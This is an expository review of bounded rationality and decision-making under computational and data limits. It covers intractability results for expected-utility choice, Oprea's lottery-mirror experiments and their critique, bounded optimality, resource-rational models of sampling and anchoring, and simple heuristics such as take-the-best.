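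Without symmetry, the agent can make its decisions in sequence and let each one depend on a few of the others. For example, someone might plan what to buy for each city they could live in and only then choose the city. The decisions about sunscreen and winter coats then affect each other only through the choice of city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing, and he proves that it is the only tractable form of expected-utility choice, assuming a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP.

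People bracket their choices. Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, reports experiments in which people divided money between risky investments, divided money between people, and shopped for goods whose value the experimenters had set. Between 40% and 43% of subjects chose consistently with narrow bracketing, compared with 0–15% for broad bracketing, which takes all the choices together. After an adjustment for how much behaviour each model allows, narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects and broad bracketing 13%. This fits Camara's prediction but does not confirm his explanation, because two decisions with two options each produce only four combinations, which anyone could compare. If people bracket such a small problem, they may be applying a habit that suits larger ones, or they may not see the decisions as connected.

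Camara also questions whether an agent with limited computing power should obey the axioms. For many objectives, under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no fast program whose choices satisfy the axioms can guarantee any fixed share of the best payoff, although fast programs that violate them can guarantee half or two-thirds of it. In the fruit puzzle, an agent that tosses a coin to choose each contract gets a fruit three-quarters of the time, because it goes without only when both relevant contracts are wrong. This agent may choose differently from the same menu on different days, so an observer testing it for consistency would record errors.

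### How far the argument reaches

A problem counts as NP-hard even if the difficult cases are rare. The theorems mean that every fast method fails on some cases, but they do not show how often an investor or a doctor meets one of those cases. Liu acknowledges this and lists features that can make Bayesian choice easy, such as probabilities that are quick to calculate or a few summary numbers that capture all the relevant evidence. How often hard cases arise in economic life remains an open question.

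Some restricted versions of Camara's problem are also easy. If a menu contains only three lotteries, the agent can evaluate each one. If outcomes are certain, more is always better, and the decisions don't constrain one another, the agent can take the largest amount available in each decision. An economist could therefore argue that people maximize expected utility on the menus that matter, whatever they do elsewhere. Camara replies that the economist should at least check that the choices in a model are tractable. He also asks why an agent known to fail on some menus should succeed on exactly the ones the economist chose to study. A program can memorize the right answers to a finite list of menus, but the extra work may slow it down or worsen its choices on other menus.

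Polynomial time is also a poor measure of what people find difficult. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable, although nobody could wait for it to finish. Adding a long column of figures is tractable too, yet people make mistakes at it. No known computer can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, but people reach their limits on much easier problems.

Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman raised a different difficulty in 2011. As Camara describes their result on consumer choice, if any utility function fits a finite set of choices, one that is easy to maximize also fits them. More than one in five of the Dutch subjects made 25 budget choices without a contradiction, but nobody could infer from those choices that a subject had solved an intractable problem, because an easily maximized utility function would explain them equally well.

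This result is compatible with Camara's. His theorem covers an agent's choices from every menu it might face, including risky ones, while Echenique, Golovin and Wierman consider what an observer can learn from a limited record of purchases. Their result makes it harder to use consistent choices as evidence for or against intractability. Someone who only wants to predict a consistent shopper can limit the search to easily maximized utility functions without worsening the fit to the observed choices. The result does not guarantee this for shoppers whose choices are inconsistent.

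### Risk or difficulty

Even a simple lottery takes some effort to evaluate, so some of the patterns that prospect theory describes might be mistakes rather than attitudes to risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk from lotteries but describing them in the same way. Subjects saw 100 boxes, for example 90 that contained $25 and 10 that contained nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the computer added up the contents of all the boxes and divided by 100, so the same boxes paid $22.50 for certain.

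In each row of a list, subjects chose between the boxes and a sure amount, which rose by $1 per row. The row where they switched to the sure amount showed how much they valued the boxes. Valuing a mirror at anything other than its average is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Oprea recruited the main sample of 184 people online, and each had a one-in-five chance of being paid according to one of their choices.

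The usual patterns appeared in both lotteries and mirrors. Subjects overvalued a set with 10 winning boxes and undervalued one with 90. With losses, they overestimated the cost of 10 losing boxes and underestimated the cost of 90. These patterns were about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. In another task, half the boxes contained −$10 and the other half a positive sum X. The mirror pays (X − 10)/2 for certain, so any X above $10 brings a gain. Subjects still required a higher X, and this apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong as in the lotteries.

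People who showed the patterns in lotteries also tended to show them in the riskless mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Oprea classified 82% of subjects as showing the patterns without risk and only 14% as showing them in lotteries alone. In a separate sample of 113 students with five times the stakes, the patterns for gains and losses were weaker in both versions, and they were 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. Loss aversion was 54% as strong in the mirrors.

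In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (2025), Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing design. Before the tasks, subjects had answered four questions about how lotteries pay and four about mirrors, and 75% made at least one error. Among the remaining 25%, the median subject valued mirrors at their true worth and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of all subjects gave a better prospect a lower value, for instance valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even subjects who made no errors on the questions did so 12.4% of the time.

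Confusion matters here because careless answers can produce the same pattern. Suppose a list runs from $0 to $25 and a subject picks a row at random. The average answer is $12.50, far above the correct $2.50 for 10 winning boxes and far below the correct $22.50 for 90. Careless subjects would make this mistake in both lotteries and mirrors, which could also produce the correlation between the two. Wu and his co-authors make this argument explicitly in the July 2025 abstract of their revised critique, which Wu circulated in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (2025).

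Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects to both the exclusions and the use of medians. The questions were meant to train subjects, who saw corrections and could not continue until they answered correctly. Only 46% of the errors in the mirror questions were consistent with subjects mistaking a mirror for a lottery, and error rates fell by more than half as the questions went on. When Oprea excluded everyone who had made an error, the average mirror values still differed from the true worth in the predicted direction in all ten tasks, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained about as strong.

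Oprea's reply weakens the case for discarding three-quarters of the sample, but his averages cannot rule out careless answers. Someone who picks a row at random overvalues the 10 winning boxes nine times in ten, which shifts the average in the predicted direction. The medians suggest that risk has a real effect, because a typical subject who made no errors valued the two versions differently. Oprea accepts that lotteries and mirrors can differ. He claims more narrowly that the mistakes people make without risk follow the pattern prospect theory describes, and predict how the same people value lotteries.

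A direct choice between $2.50 for certain and a set of 10 winning boxes is a better test, because random answers then push the results towards an even split instead of towards prospect theory. Two such experiments produced conflicting results. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found in 2023 that people made almost the same choices with mirrors as with lotteries. Wu's own experiment, as Data Colada reports it, found large differences. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the boxes were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. It is still unsettled how much of prospect theory describes mistakes.

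Even if Oprea is right, intractability does not explain the mistakes in his experiment, because nine-tenths of $25 is easy to calculate and using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea attributes the mistakes to the effort of setting up the problem and paying attention to it, which people avoid by using shortcuts. NP-hardness is a strong reason to doubt that any agent can be exactly rational on every problem, but predicting a particular error requires knowing which shortcut the agent takes.

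## How approximate reasoning leaves predictable errors

A hard problem allows many shortcuts, and each one produces its own errors. To predict which shortcut an agent takes, researchers often start by assuming it takes the best one available to it. Computer scientists formalized this assumption as bounded optimality, and psychologists have since used it to explain many human mistakes.

### The best program a machine can run

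An engineer who builds an agent doesn't choose its actions one by one. In 1995, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that a standard of rationality should therefore apply to the agent's program, which is what the engineer controls. A program l* is bounded-optimal for a machine M and a set of environments E if

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L(M).

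L(M) is the set of programs the machine can run, and argmax means the one with the highest V. V is the utility of everything that happens when the machine runs the program, averaged over environments according to their probability. Perfect rationality instead requires the best conceivable response to what the agent observes, even if no program could produce it in time.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate bounded optimality with tournament chess on a personal computer. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs. Far fewer play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters. Any program with that score is bounded-optimal, although it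 will still make bad moves.

Their main example is a machine that reads addresses on letters and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and score an average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 per letter if they finish. If the next letter always comes after eight seconds, the best program uses the slowest procedure. If the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment within ten seconds, the slowest procedure finishes only three times in ten and averages 0.21 per letter. The five-second procedure finishes half the time and averages 0.25, and no combination of the three does better. A sorter that uses the five-second procedure will misread some addresses that the slowest would have read correctly, and someone who knows how the letters arrive can predict this.

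Russell and Subramanian prove that when each second of running time reduces value by the same amount c, the best program of this kind is the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is its quality and t its running time. Likewise, the value of a further computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the value of the time and other resources it uses.

### Resource-rational analysis

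The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned this idea into a method for studying people. They look for the heuristic h* that a brain B should use for a particular kind of decision:

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost] }, over all heuristics h that B can carry out.

The first term is the expected utility of the resulting decision or judgment. The second is what the person gives up by spending time and mental effort on this decision instead of others. People rarely know their environment fully, so another version of the formula averages over all the environments that fit what they have learned or inherited.

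The method has five steps.

1. Describe what some mental ability is for, as a problem with an ideal solution.
2. Specify which algorithms the mind might use to approximate that solution, what their resources cost, and how much greater accuracy is worth.
3. Find the algorithm that makes the best trade between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with data on people.
5. If they disagree, revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat the analysis, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

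The older method of rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed around 1990, assumes as few computational limits as possible. It can explain errors caused by applying a good rule in an unfamiliar setting, but not errors caused by a shortage of time or memory. Lieder and Griffiths add those limits in the second step.

### Deciding from a single sample

Someone who cannot calculate the probability of an outcome may still be able to imagine possible outcomes or recall past ones. Psychologists treat each imagined or remembered case as a sample. In "One and Done" (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues worked out how many samples an agent should take before acting.

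In a simple version, one of two options is right, and option A has a 0.7 probability of being the right one. The agent doesn't know this probability, but each of its mental samples favours A with the same probability. The agent takes an odd number of samples and chooses the option that most of them favour.

With one sample, the agent picks A 70% of the time. It is right when it picks A and A is right, or picks B and B is right, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. With three samples, it picks A when at least two favour A, which happens with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%. Its accuracy is 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 61%. With unlimited samples, it would always pick A and be right 70% of the time. The first sample raises accuracy eight points above a coin toss, and the next two together add just over three.

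Whether the extra accuracy is worth the time depends on how long the agent takes to act and how serious its errors are. In the table below, each sample takes one second, a right choice earns €1, and the agent repeatedly makes the same kind of decision.

| Samples | Picks A | Accuracy | Hourly earnings: 10 seconds to act, errors earn nothing | Hourly earnings: 60 seconds to act, errors earn nothing | Hourly earnings: 10 seconds to act, errors cost €1 |
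|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58.0% | €189.82 | €34.23 | €52.36 |
| 3 | 78% | 61.4% | €169.92 | €35.06 | €62.92 |
| 5 | 84% | 63.5% | €152.34 | €35.16 | €64.69 |
| 7 | 87% | 65.0% | €137.56 | €34.90 | €63.35 |

If acting takes ten seconds and errors earn nothing, the agent does best to stop after one sample, because thinking longer leaves time for fewer decisions. One sample beats three if acting takes less than about 33 times as long as sampling. If an error loses as much as a right choice earns, the limit falls to about 3.8 times. Lieder and Griffiths report a similar figure from Vul and colleagues, who found a single sample best when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating the action.

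Raising all the payoffs in proportion would not change the best number of samples in any column. Higher stakes justify more thought only if they rise relative to what the agent could gain by spending its time elsewhere. Suppose each sample takes one second, a second is worth one cent, a right choice earns €1 and an error earns nothing. Going from one sample to three adds 3.4 cents to the expected prize and costs two cents. Going from three to five adds 2.1 cents for the same cost. The next two samples would add only 1.5 cents, so the agent should stop at five. If the prize is ten cents, the first extra pair adds only about a third of a cent, so the agent should stop at one.

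The value of a computation can also depend on what follows it. A second sample alone doesn't improve accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and breaking ties with a coin flip leaves accuracy at 58%. An agent that considers only one more sample at a time will therefore stop after the first, even when two more would be worth taking. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson proposed in 2005 that people choose their mental steps in this short-sighted way because planning a series of steps is too difficult. In a 2006 experiment, Gabaix and colleagues found that this model predicted how people searched for information, including their mistakes.

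When one of two options has a 70% chance of being right, an agent that stops after one sample picks it 70% of the time. An ideal agent would always pick it, and one that chose at random would pick it half the time. When people and other animals choose repeatedly between two options that are rewarded at random, they often pick each one about as often as it is rewarded. Psychologists call this probability matching.

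Unlike a fixed rate of slips, this error depends on how likely each option is to be right. A noise model in which the agent picks the less likely option 30% of the time fits the example equally well. But if A were right 90% of the time, an agent that takes one sample would pick it 90% of the time, while under the noise model it would still pick A 70% of the time. If A is right with probability p, where p is at least one half, the sampling agent's accuracy falls short of the ideal by (2p − 1)(1 − p). The shortfall is zero when the options are equally good or when one is certain to be right, and it is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when p is 0.75.

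According to Lieder and Griffiths, studies by Nir Vulkan in 2000 and by David Shanks and colleagues in 2002 found that people gradually move from matching to always picking the likelier option as the money at stake grows. The sampling account predicts this, but so does any theory in which people take more care when more is at stake. People might also keep switching between options because they suspect a hidden pattern in the payoffs, and biologists have an evolutionary explanation for matching that requires no mental sampling. A sharper test would vary how long people take to act while keeping the payoffs the same, because the sampling account then predicts how often they should match.

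Sampling outcomes in proportion to their probability works badly for rare disasters. An agent that imagines ten outcomes will overlook a 1% risk nine times in ten. It may therefore do better to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that this is why people worry too much about air crashes and hope too much for lottery wins. But small samples can then explain why an agent ignores a rare event or why it exaggerates one, depending on how the theorist assumes the agent draws the samples.

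### Anchoring as adjustment that stops early

When people estimate a number, their answers tend to be too close to the number they start from, even if somebody else suggested it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this anchoring bias in 1974, and psychologists usually took it as a sign that people think too little. In two papers from 2018, Lieder and colleagues proposed instead that people stop adjusting when the gain in accuracy would no longer justify the extra time and effort.

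Suppose someone is guessing the age of a building. The evidence they know supports an answer of 100 years, but they start from a suggestion of 20. Each adjustment halves the remaining error. They can't see how large that error is, so they choose the number of adjustments that suits a typical starting error of 80 years. Each year of error costs them one cent, and each adjustment takes time worth eight cents. The first adjustment saves 40 cents, the second 20 and the third 10. The fourth would save only five cents, so they stop after three and answer 90.

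If the same person starts from 180, they answer 110, and if they start from 260, they answer 120. If their time becomes twice as valuable, they make only two adjustments, and the answers from 20 and 180 move to 80 and 120. Unlike random errors, these errors always lie on the side of the starting point, and they grow with both its distance from the right answer and the value of time.

In the actual model, the mind cannot move directly toward an answer it doesn't know, so it proposes a change to its current guess, then accepts or rejects the change partly by chance. The probabilities are set so that enough of these steps would converge on the answer Bayes' rule gives, but after only a few, the guess is still influenced by where it started. Other researchers have used the same mechanism to explain how people judge probabilities, diagnose illnesses and work out causes.

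Lieder and Griffiths claim only that many anchoring biases are consistent with an optimal number of adjustments. A simpler explanation for some of them is that people take a suggested number as a hint, which would influence their answers without any adjustment. If people are adjusting, the starting point should influence them less when they have more time or a stronger reason to be accurate, whereas the influence of a hint should stay the same.

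### How people search and plan

Experiments on thinking usually reveal only the final choice. To see the steps leading up to it, Lieder, Griffiths and a colleague had people choose among several bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. People knew the probability of each colour but had to click a cell on a display to see what a bet paid for that colour. Their clicks showed which information they considered, in what order, and when they stopped.

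In this 2017 study, the researchers also had a computer search for the strategies that best balanced the quality of the choice against the effort of gathering information. For bets with low stakes and one very likely colour, it found a previously undescribed strategy. A person using it checks only what each bet pays for the most likely colour and takes the first bet whose payoff is high enough, such as 22 cents. This combines satisficing with a rule that considers only the most important piece of information. The errors are predictable, because someone using this strategy will pass over a bet that pays 20 cents for the likely colour and several dollars for the others.

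In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically in the kinds of problems for which it was best. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to known data, since the researchers derived the strategy before looking for it. The result is also harder to explain as a fixed habit of checking the most likely outcome first. But people might have learned the strategy during the experiment rather than already being adapted to such problems.

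In studies from 2017 and 2018, Frederick Callaway, Lieder and colleagues found that people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and that their individual steps agreed with the best strategy about 55% of the time. The analysis also correctly predicted how people's strategies would differ between environments, and that people would lower their standards as they gathered more information. The two percentages are hard to interpret without a score for random planning, like the one that simulated choosers provided in the Dutch budget experiment.

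Nearly half of the planning steps departed from the best strategy, so the limits the researchers assumed do not explain everything people did. The researchers might have missed a limit, or people might have planned badly. Several strategies can also achieve almost the same result, which may be why people scored much higher on the outcome than on the individual steps.

In some tasks, people depart from the best strategy in a consistent direction. One standard experiment has people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and pays them for correct answers over a fixed period. In the usual model, the mind adds up the evidence for one answer and subtracts the evidence for the other until the difference reaches a threshold. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues calculated in 2006 which threshold earns the most per second. According to a 2014 review by Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen,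 people wait for more evidence than that threshold requires. Psychologists usually draw the opposite conclusion from anchoring, that people stop thinking too soon.

### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths' article raise the worry that a theorist free to choose an agent's limits can make any behaviour look optimal. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus write that, in the extreme, the claim that people act optimally within their limits is meaningless, because a brain can never do more than its own structure allows. The psychologist Dobromir Rahnev gives the example that people often underuse probabilities an experimenter has told them. They might be choosing optimally with a distorted sense of probability, or choosing badly with a more accurate one, and a model with adjustable distortions can fit their choices either way.

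Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that researchers assume a different limit for each topic: time in studies of decisions, storage in studies of memory, and the number of variables in studies of reasoning. They propose a single limit for all three, the amount of information a mental channel can carry. Richard Lewis and Andrew Howes add that a separate term for mental effort gives the modeller another quantity to adjust.

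Lieder and Griffiths reply that they are offering a method for finding mental mechanisms, not trying to prove people rational. They agree with Rahnev that a successful model shows only that the assumption of optimality was useful. They reject the single limit because a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory, but accept that researchers should measure limits independently wherever possible. If researchers must estimate a limit from behaviour, they should judge the model by how well it predicts something it was not designed to explain.

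This reply protects the general assumption from refutation, so the assumption cannot count as a discovery about people. A specific model can still be refuted. To test the sampling model, an experimenter could measure how long people take to imagine one outcome, then design a task in which acting takes ten times as long as that. With a prize of €1 and no penalty for errors, the model predicts that people will take one sample and pick the likelier option 70% of the time. With a penalty of €1, it predicts that they will take five samples and pick that option 84% of the time. The experimenter sets the payoffs and measures the time beforehand, so neither can be adjusted afterwards to fit the results. If people pick the likelier option equally often in both versions, the model is wrong.

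The experimenter should also choose a task in which the number of samples substantially affects how much the agent earns. If acting takes 60 seconds and errors earn nothing, an agent that takes one sample earns within 3% of the maximum, and learning would hardly correct such a small loss. If acting takes ten seconds and errors are penalized, the same agent earns about 19% less than the maximum. Lieder and Griffiths concede that adaptation need not produce the best mechanism when many others do almost as well.

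Another test is to compare people with different cognitive resources. In their commentary, Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin point out that children's limits are relatively easy to estimate and change with age. Bejjanki and colleagues found that six- and seven-year-olds combined what they saw with what they had learned as well as adults did in a simple task. Earlier studies with harder tasks had found that children under about eight to twelve combine uncertain evidence poorly. Those errors therefore seem to come from limited attention and control, as a resource-rational account would predict, rather than from lacking the necessary mental procedure.

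Davis and Marcus also describe failures that seem too harmful to be optimal, such as parachutists forgetting to pull their ripcords and hundreds of people dying while taking selfies. Lieder and Griffiths answer that a mechanism can be the best on average across all the situations a person may face and still fail badly in some of them. They add that human memory may suit the environments in which it evolved better than modern ones. The point about averages is correct, so isolated disasters cannot refute the theory. The appeal to past environments is weaker unless someone can establish what those environments were like, because otherwise the past becomes another limit that theorists can adjust to fit the errors they observe.

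Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues point out that people sometimes respond to evidence in the wrong direction, which is a harder problem. A shortage of time or memory might explain why someone changes their mind too little, but it doesn't obviously explain why they become more confident in a belief after accepting evidence against it. In a 1975 study by Daniel Batson, Christians read a fake news report that archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted to fraud. Those who disbelieved the report kept their faith as it was, while those who believed it became more certain that Jesus was the son of God.

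Lieder and Griffiths point to published models that explain such reactions as rational. But Mandelbaum and colleagues had already objected that these models assume people distrust the source, an assumption that doesn't hold for people who accepted the report. On the available evidence, Batson's result remains a counterexample. The error is still structured, because the belief's importance to the person predicts its direction, but limited computation doesn't seem to explain it.

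The second case is a weight illusion involving three boxes of the same size, one weighing 250 grams and the others 30 grams each. People report that the heavy box feels heavier alone than all three do together, even though the three include it. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people estimate volume and density separately, pull each estimate towards what is usual, and multiply the two.

Suppose the usual volume is two boxes, and people shift their volume estimates halfway towards it but judge density accurately. The single box then seems to weigh 1.5 × 250 = 375 grams. The three together, with an average density of 103 grams per box, seem to weigh 2.5 × 103, or about 258 grams, which reproduces the illusion. But if people also shift their density estimates halfway towards a value midway between the two densities, the single box seems to weigh 320 grams and all three 350, and the illusion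 disappears. So the explanation depends on how strongly people correct each estimate. Until someone measures this separately, the model shows only that sensible inference could produce the illusion.

### Deciding how much to think

If an agent should think only as long as thinking is worthwhile, it seems to need a way to decide how long that is, and this decision also takes thought. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates the resulting regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. At first, the options are sums of money. But the person could also deliberate in various ways before choosing a sum, so a fuller description of the problem includes these methods. It should then include ways of choosing a method, and ways of choosing among those, because every reason for adding one level is also a reason for adding the next.

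Some theorists have studied the higher levels. Barton Lipman proved that the series of problems eventually converges, though typically only after uncountably many levels. Philippe Mongin studied conditions under which rational choice at every level above a certain point leads to the same action. Thorstad notes that such hierarchies have little to do with an agent that has trouble with the original problem.

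Russell and Subramanian found the same difficulty in machines. A chess program could first compute which positions are most worth examining, but this is often harder than choosing a move. They avoid the regress by looking for the program that does best over the agent's whole life, instead of the best deliberation for each decision. A program can contain a simple rule for when to stop thinking, which the agent just follows. The agent in the sampling example can take one sample every time without considering how many to take.

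An engineer can search for such a program before the machine runs. In people, Lieder and Griffiths attribute this search to evolution, childhood development and learning. This answers Simon's objection to Stigler, because a person doesn't have to calculate the best amount of search if an earlier process has produced a suitable rule. When people do choose between ways of thinking, they may use another imperfect rule, so they will sometimes act too soon and sometimes think too long.

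The regress then stops, but the quality of the rule depends on the process that produced it. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford argue in their commentary that no learner can be certain of the statistics of its environment from limited experience. People's rules may therefore remain worse than the best their brains could run, even after long practice, and more so if the environment keeps changing. A theory of error based on limited computation also needs an account of selection to explain which of the possible rules an agent has.

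### Sensible rules and foolish choices

A good rule can produce a choice that looks plainly wrong. The economist Frank Knight accepted this paradox in 1921, writing that sometimes "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad describes a person booking a conference hotel who takes the first room that costs under $150, lies within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. This rule is a reasonable way to save time, but the person may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one for nearly $150. They would probably change their mind if they saw the two side by side.

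Most theorists of bounded rationality follow Simon and call a choice rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this requires the same verdict on an action, the reasoning behind it and the control of that reasoning. In a well-known puzzle he uses as an example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs ten cents, though the right answer is five. There is evidence that they know they might be wrong, so the mistake does not seem to come from a failure to monitor their own thinking. Judging all three by a single standard makes it hard to say what did go wrong, so Thorstad defends an alternative he calls level separation.

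Judging the rule and the choice separately also makes the hotel case easier to describe. The search rule can be the best one for a busy person even though the room it leads them to choose is a mistake by the standard of expected utility. Lieder and Griffiths would rather reserve the term "cognitive bias" for departures from the best use of limited resources. That may be fairer to people, but researchers would then have to know a person's limits before they could identify an error.

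Correcting one error can also make an agent worse off if its limits stay in place. Daoust, in *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*, imagines a woman who knows that a claim has a 60% chance of being true but cannot bring her confidence in it below 80%. The most accurate confidence she can have that the claim is false is 40%, the real chance, although consistency requires 20%. If error is measured as the squared difference between confidence and truth, her expected total error is 0.52 with the 40% figure and 0.56 with the 20% figure. An observer would be right to record an inconsistency when her two figures add up to 120%, but persuading her to lower the 40% to 20% would make her beliefs less accurate.

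## Simple rules, scarce data and the fit to an environment

An agent with unlimited computing power would still make errors if it had to learn about the world from a few examples. Suppose a commuter wants to predict how long a new bus route will take tomorrow. Trips average 34 minutes, but the commuter has made only four and doesn't know the true average. Trip times have a variance of 100, so a typical trip differs from the average by about ten minutes. The commuter can predict the average of the four trips, or ignore them and guess 30 minutes, the usual time for routes of this length. Both predictions are easy to compute, so more computing power would not improve either one.

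### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians compare such rules by splitting the average squared error into parts. Let f be the true average, y tomorrow's actual time and g the rule's prediction. Let ḡ be the average of the predictions the rule would make over all the samples of four trips that the commuter might have had. Then

y − g = (y − f) + (f − ḡ) + (ḡ − g).

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and some cross products. The cross products average to zero, because tomorrow's deviation from f has nothing to do with earlier trips and the deviations of g from ḡ cancel out over samples. This leaves

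average squared error = (f − ḡ)² + average of (g − ḡ)² + average of (y − f)²,

or bias² + variance + noise. Bias is the rule's average error, variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample, and noise is the part that no rule can predict.

| Rule, after four trips | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the trips | 0 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Always guess 30 minutes | 16 | 0 | 100 | 116 |
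| Go halfway between the two | 4 | 6.25 | 100 | 110.25 |

The fixed guess is wrong on average, yet it beats the unbiased rule until the commuter has made seven trips. After 25 trips, the unbiased rule has a variance of only 4 and beats the other two.

Anyone who knows the rule and the route can predict the bias of the fixed guess, which is four minutes too low on average. Errors from variance look random unless the observer knows which trips the commuter made. If the four trips were slow, the prediction will be too high.

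In a similar example from *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) invented a place whose temperature over the year follows a cubic curve, then fitted polynomials of different degrees to samples of 30 noisy readings. The quadratic predicted new temperatures better than the tenth-degree polynomial, even though only the latter can match the true pattern. The more flexible curve also fitted the noise in each sample, which is called overfitting.

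This sum holds only for squared error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bias and variance combine by multiplication when answers are either right or wrong. Variance can then help. If a rule's average estimate favours the wrong one of two options, variation between samples will occasionally lead it to the right one.

### The take-the-best rule

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that people often do well with simple rules because they keep variance low. His best-known example is take-the-best, which he and Daniel Goldstein published in 1996. People can use it to judge, for example, which of two cities has more people, from cues such as whether a city is a regional capital. A cue's validity is R / (R + W), where R and W are the numbers of pairs in which it points to the right and wrong city. If a person knows ten pairs in which only one city is a capital, and the capital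 has more people in nine of them, the cue's validity is 0.9.

1. If you recognize only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognize neither, guess.
2. If you recognize both, recall the most valid cue for each.
3. If one city has the cue and the other doesn't, or you don't know whether it does, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise, go on to the next most valid cue. If no cues are left, guess.

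*Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* gives the example of a person who has heard of both Milan and Modena. The person recalls that Milan is a state capital and Modena isn't, and chooses Milan without considering anything else.

The rule's mistakes are easy to predict. In *One-Reason Decision Making*, Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) applied it to 1987 data on homelessness in American cities. The most valid of the six cues was rent control, with a validity of 0.90. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had rent control, so the rule moved on to the share of empty homes, which was below the median only in Chicago, and correctly picked Chicago as the city with the higher homelessness rate. New York did have rent control, so the rule ranked it above Chicago, and no combination of the other five cues could have changed that. This ranking was wrong, as Chicago had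 6,618 homeless people per million and New York had 5,024.

### Known data and new data

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for combining cues, which weights them to best fit the known cases while allowing for correlations between them. They also tested tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, and Minimalist, which works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order.

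The 20 data sets covered subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school dropout rates, with 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues each. Each method learned from a random half of the objects and then compared pairs from the other half. The table gives averages over all 20 sets.

| Method | Cues used | Right on known data | Right on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
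| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate of the four on the cases it was fitted to, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones, while that of take-the-best fell by four. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that experienced decision theorists had expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression. In a 1999 study by Laura Martignon and Kathryn Laskey, a Bayesian network that estimated the dependencies between cues beat take-the-best by up to three points on average, but it took days of computing time.

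Ten of the data sets came from a textbook on regression, so the selection does not obviously favour simple rules. But 20 sets are few, and the advantage over regression shrank in a larger test. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann used 63 data sets and trained each method on half the objects. Logistic regression, a version designed for either-or outcomes, got 74.7% of new comparisons right, take-the-best 74.3%, the single best cue alone 73.4% and tallying 72.5%. On this evidence, take-the-best is about as accurate as regression when half the cases are available for learning, even though it usually ignores most of the cues.

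### Where simple rules win and lose

Take-the-best is ecologically rational when it suits its setting, which depends partly on the number of cues and how much each contributes. Gigerenzer and colleagues analyse three cases.

- **One cue outweighs the rest.** Suppose the best weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first outweighs the other three together, and the second outweighs the last two. No weighted sum of the cues can then beat take-the-best if it uses them in this order. Four of the 20 data sets had weights of this kind. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the second and third cues together should overrule the first, and take-the-best goes wrong whenever they do.
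- **Cues are scarce.** Three yes-or-no cues can distinguish at most eight objects. When there are no more cues than it would take to give every object its own profile, take-the-best beats tallying in most environments with fewer than 1,000 objects.
- **Cues are abundant.** Additional cues help tallying more, because they can correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. Take-the-best seldom reaches them.

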